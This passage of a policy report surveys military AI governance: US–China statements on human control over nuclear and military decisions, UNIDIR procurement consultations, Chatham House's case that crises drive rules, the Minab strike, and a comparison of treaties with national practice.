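An understanding between the United States and China could matter more than any of these documents, because each government cites the other as its reason to hurry. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

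| Date | What one or both governments said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each government's own account of the talks |
| September 2026 | The countries will hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents | American announcement |
| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | Chinese account of the talks |
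| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" are needed | Spoken by Trump, without details |
| November 2026 | People must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Spoken by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke describes Trump's remark and the Chinese account in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Only Bessent's claim would cover targeting software, and it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

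The Lima statement is the firmest of the five because both governments published it, but it is not a treaty and neither side can inspect the other's compliance. It is also narrower than the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which would include software that interprets warning signals or drafts options for a president. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader with six minutes to respond to a false alarm generated by software would still formally be in control.

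### Turning principles into purchasing rules

The Dutch government announced a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first REAIM summit. The commission's main report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025. It mainly recommends that governments and companies build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first design and apply them until its retirement. The commissioners also wanted people to remain responsible for the use of force and to keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons. Their emphasis on design contrasts with the Geneva text of a year later, from which delegates removed design and development altogether.

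*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, by Afina, describes an exercise in which UNIDIR tried out similar ideas. The institute ran it at consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York between May and December 2025. Officials, company staff, academics and campaigners worked through a fictional scenario that followed military AI from design and purchase through use and later review.

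In the purchasing stage, participants prioritized the assurances a buyer might demand, such as proof of testing, for electronic warfare systems, swarms of uncrewed surveillance vehicles, and decision support systems. UNIDIR put the answers on a common scale to compare systems and regions. In the later stage, participants discussed how to respond to an incident involving an AI system, manage the resulting crisis, and lower the risk of another.

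Afina reports that accountability depended heavily on practical choices, including how designers lay out a user's screen, what purchasing guidelines require and what records people keep. Regions differed in which assurances they prioritised. In the wider consultations, states said they now needed tools and guidance more than further principles. The countries with the fewest specialists and the least data saw the risks and their own options differently from other countries.

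Participants in such an exercise are not protecting a budget or fighting a war, and people who attend a consultation on responsible AI probably care about it more than the average purchasing officer. Their answers therefore show what buyers who favour responsible AI would ask for. The finding about screens is easier to believe because it fits Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. If a purchasing officer had required the software to display the age of every database entry, those staff would have had a reason to check again.

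### Whether a crisis would produce rules

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that better summits cannot end the deadlock. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential models. Smaller powers fear losing access to the technology. Rapid progress may therefore come only after a disaster, when governments have more to lose from delay than from agreement. A crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes cooperation look like the solution.

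Researchers have studied three past crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed the Basel III standards for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led states to strengthen their cyber authorities and helped clarify what conduct in cyberspace they would not accept. The researchers treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They also cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, after which states agreed on international safety norms.

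Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a response works best when institutions, technical expertise and monitoring already exist. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines", and to give AI safety institutes formal powers for emergencies. They also recommend tools for shutting models down, private channels between rival governments, better information sharing by companies, and plans for explaining a crisis to the public without causing panic.

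The history gives only limited support to the hope for binding change expressed in the paper. Basel III has no legal force of its own, and countries apply it through their own laws. The WannaCry cyberattack led to no treaty. Chernobyl is the best precedent for binding rules, since states adopted conventions on notification and assistance within five months, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft those conventions. States also had monitoring in place, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had disclosed the accident.

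The strike on the school in Minab is the closest thing to a test that military AI has had. Two days later, the experts on autonomous weapons began a week of talks in Geneva. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate had risen from over 40 to over 70. Most of the new supporters must have settled their position before the strike, because ministries seldom change policy in two days. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cited the American use of AI in Iran among the reasons for a treaty. In November the United States still opposed a binding text and could still veto one.

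Several differences from Chernobyl help to explain this. Radiation crossed borders and frightened the governments that had to agree on the rules, while the people who died at Minab were citizens of a country at war with the United States. Nobody outside the Pentagon can detect what Maven displayed, so other governments have no equivalent of Sweden's radiation measurements. AI's role is also disputed, and the missiles were not autonomous weapons, so diplomats in Geneva could fairly reply that Minab was outside their subject.

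Nine months is too short a time to refute the argument by Wilkinson and colleagues, who never claimed that every disaster leads to reform. Governments took about two years to agree Basel III after the worst weeks of the financial crisis. But Minab suggests that who suffers a disaster matters more than its size, and that a crisis may weaken vetoes only when it harms the states that hold them.

### A treaty or national practice

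Supporters of a treaty want rules that outlast a government. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's definition of Responsible AI in one memorandum, whereas a state leaving a treaty must do so openly and usually after a notice period. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* adds that common rules would give developers clarity about what they may build. The ICRC also worries that users of these weapons will probably not know whom or what they are about to strike.

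Opponents point out that restraint is worth little if an enemy does not share it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said in an NPR story that criminals and armed groups can buy or build autonomous weapons. She was arguing for urgency, but this also limits what any treaty can do, since those groups will not sign one. States could still use a treaty to restrict sales to them.

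Verification is the hardest problem. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and an engineer can turn one into the other with a software update. Proving the difference could require inspecting the code, which China and probably the United States would refuse to allow. States have accepted the ban on blinding lasers and the rules on distinction and proportionality without inspectors, and these still give prosecutors, allies and officers a standard to cite. However, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no inspectors, and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway.

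National practice covers what a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss, including targeting software, and a ministry can update it as models change. States at UNIDIR's consultations reported progress since 2024 on defence AI strategies, legal reviews and purchasing, though they were describing their own work. But no foreign government can hold a ministry to its own directive, and Britain's experience shows that a ministry may lack the staff to apply even a detailed one.

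The two approaches are compatible, and the stronger case is for using each where it fits. A short protocol banning weapons whose effects users cannot predict would be worth having even without inspectors, mainly for the autonomous drones that armies are only beginning to field. It would not have protected the children at Minab. For mistakes like that one, the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl suggests a more modest rule. A state that killed civilians in a strike planned with AI would have to publish, by a fixed date, what the software displayed and who approved the target. Compliance would not require inspecting the model. The Pentagon's refusal to release its own findings suggests that even this rule would be hard to agree on.
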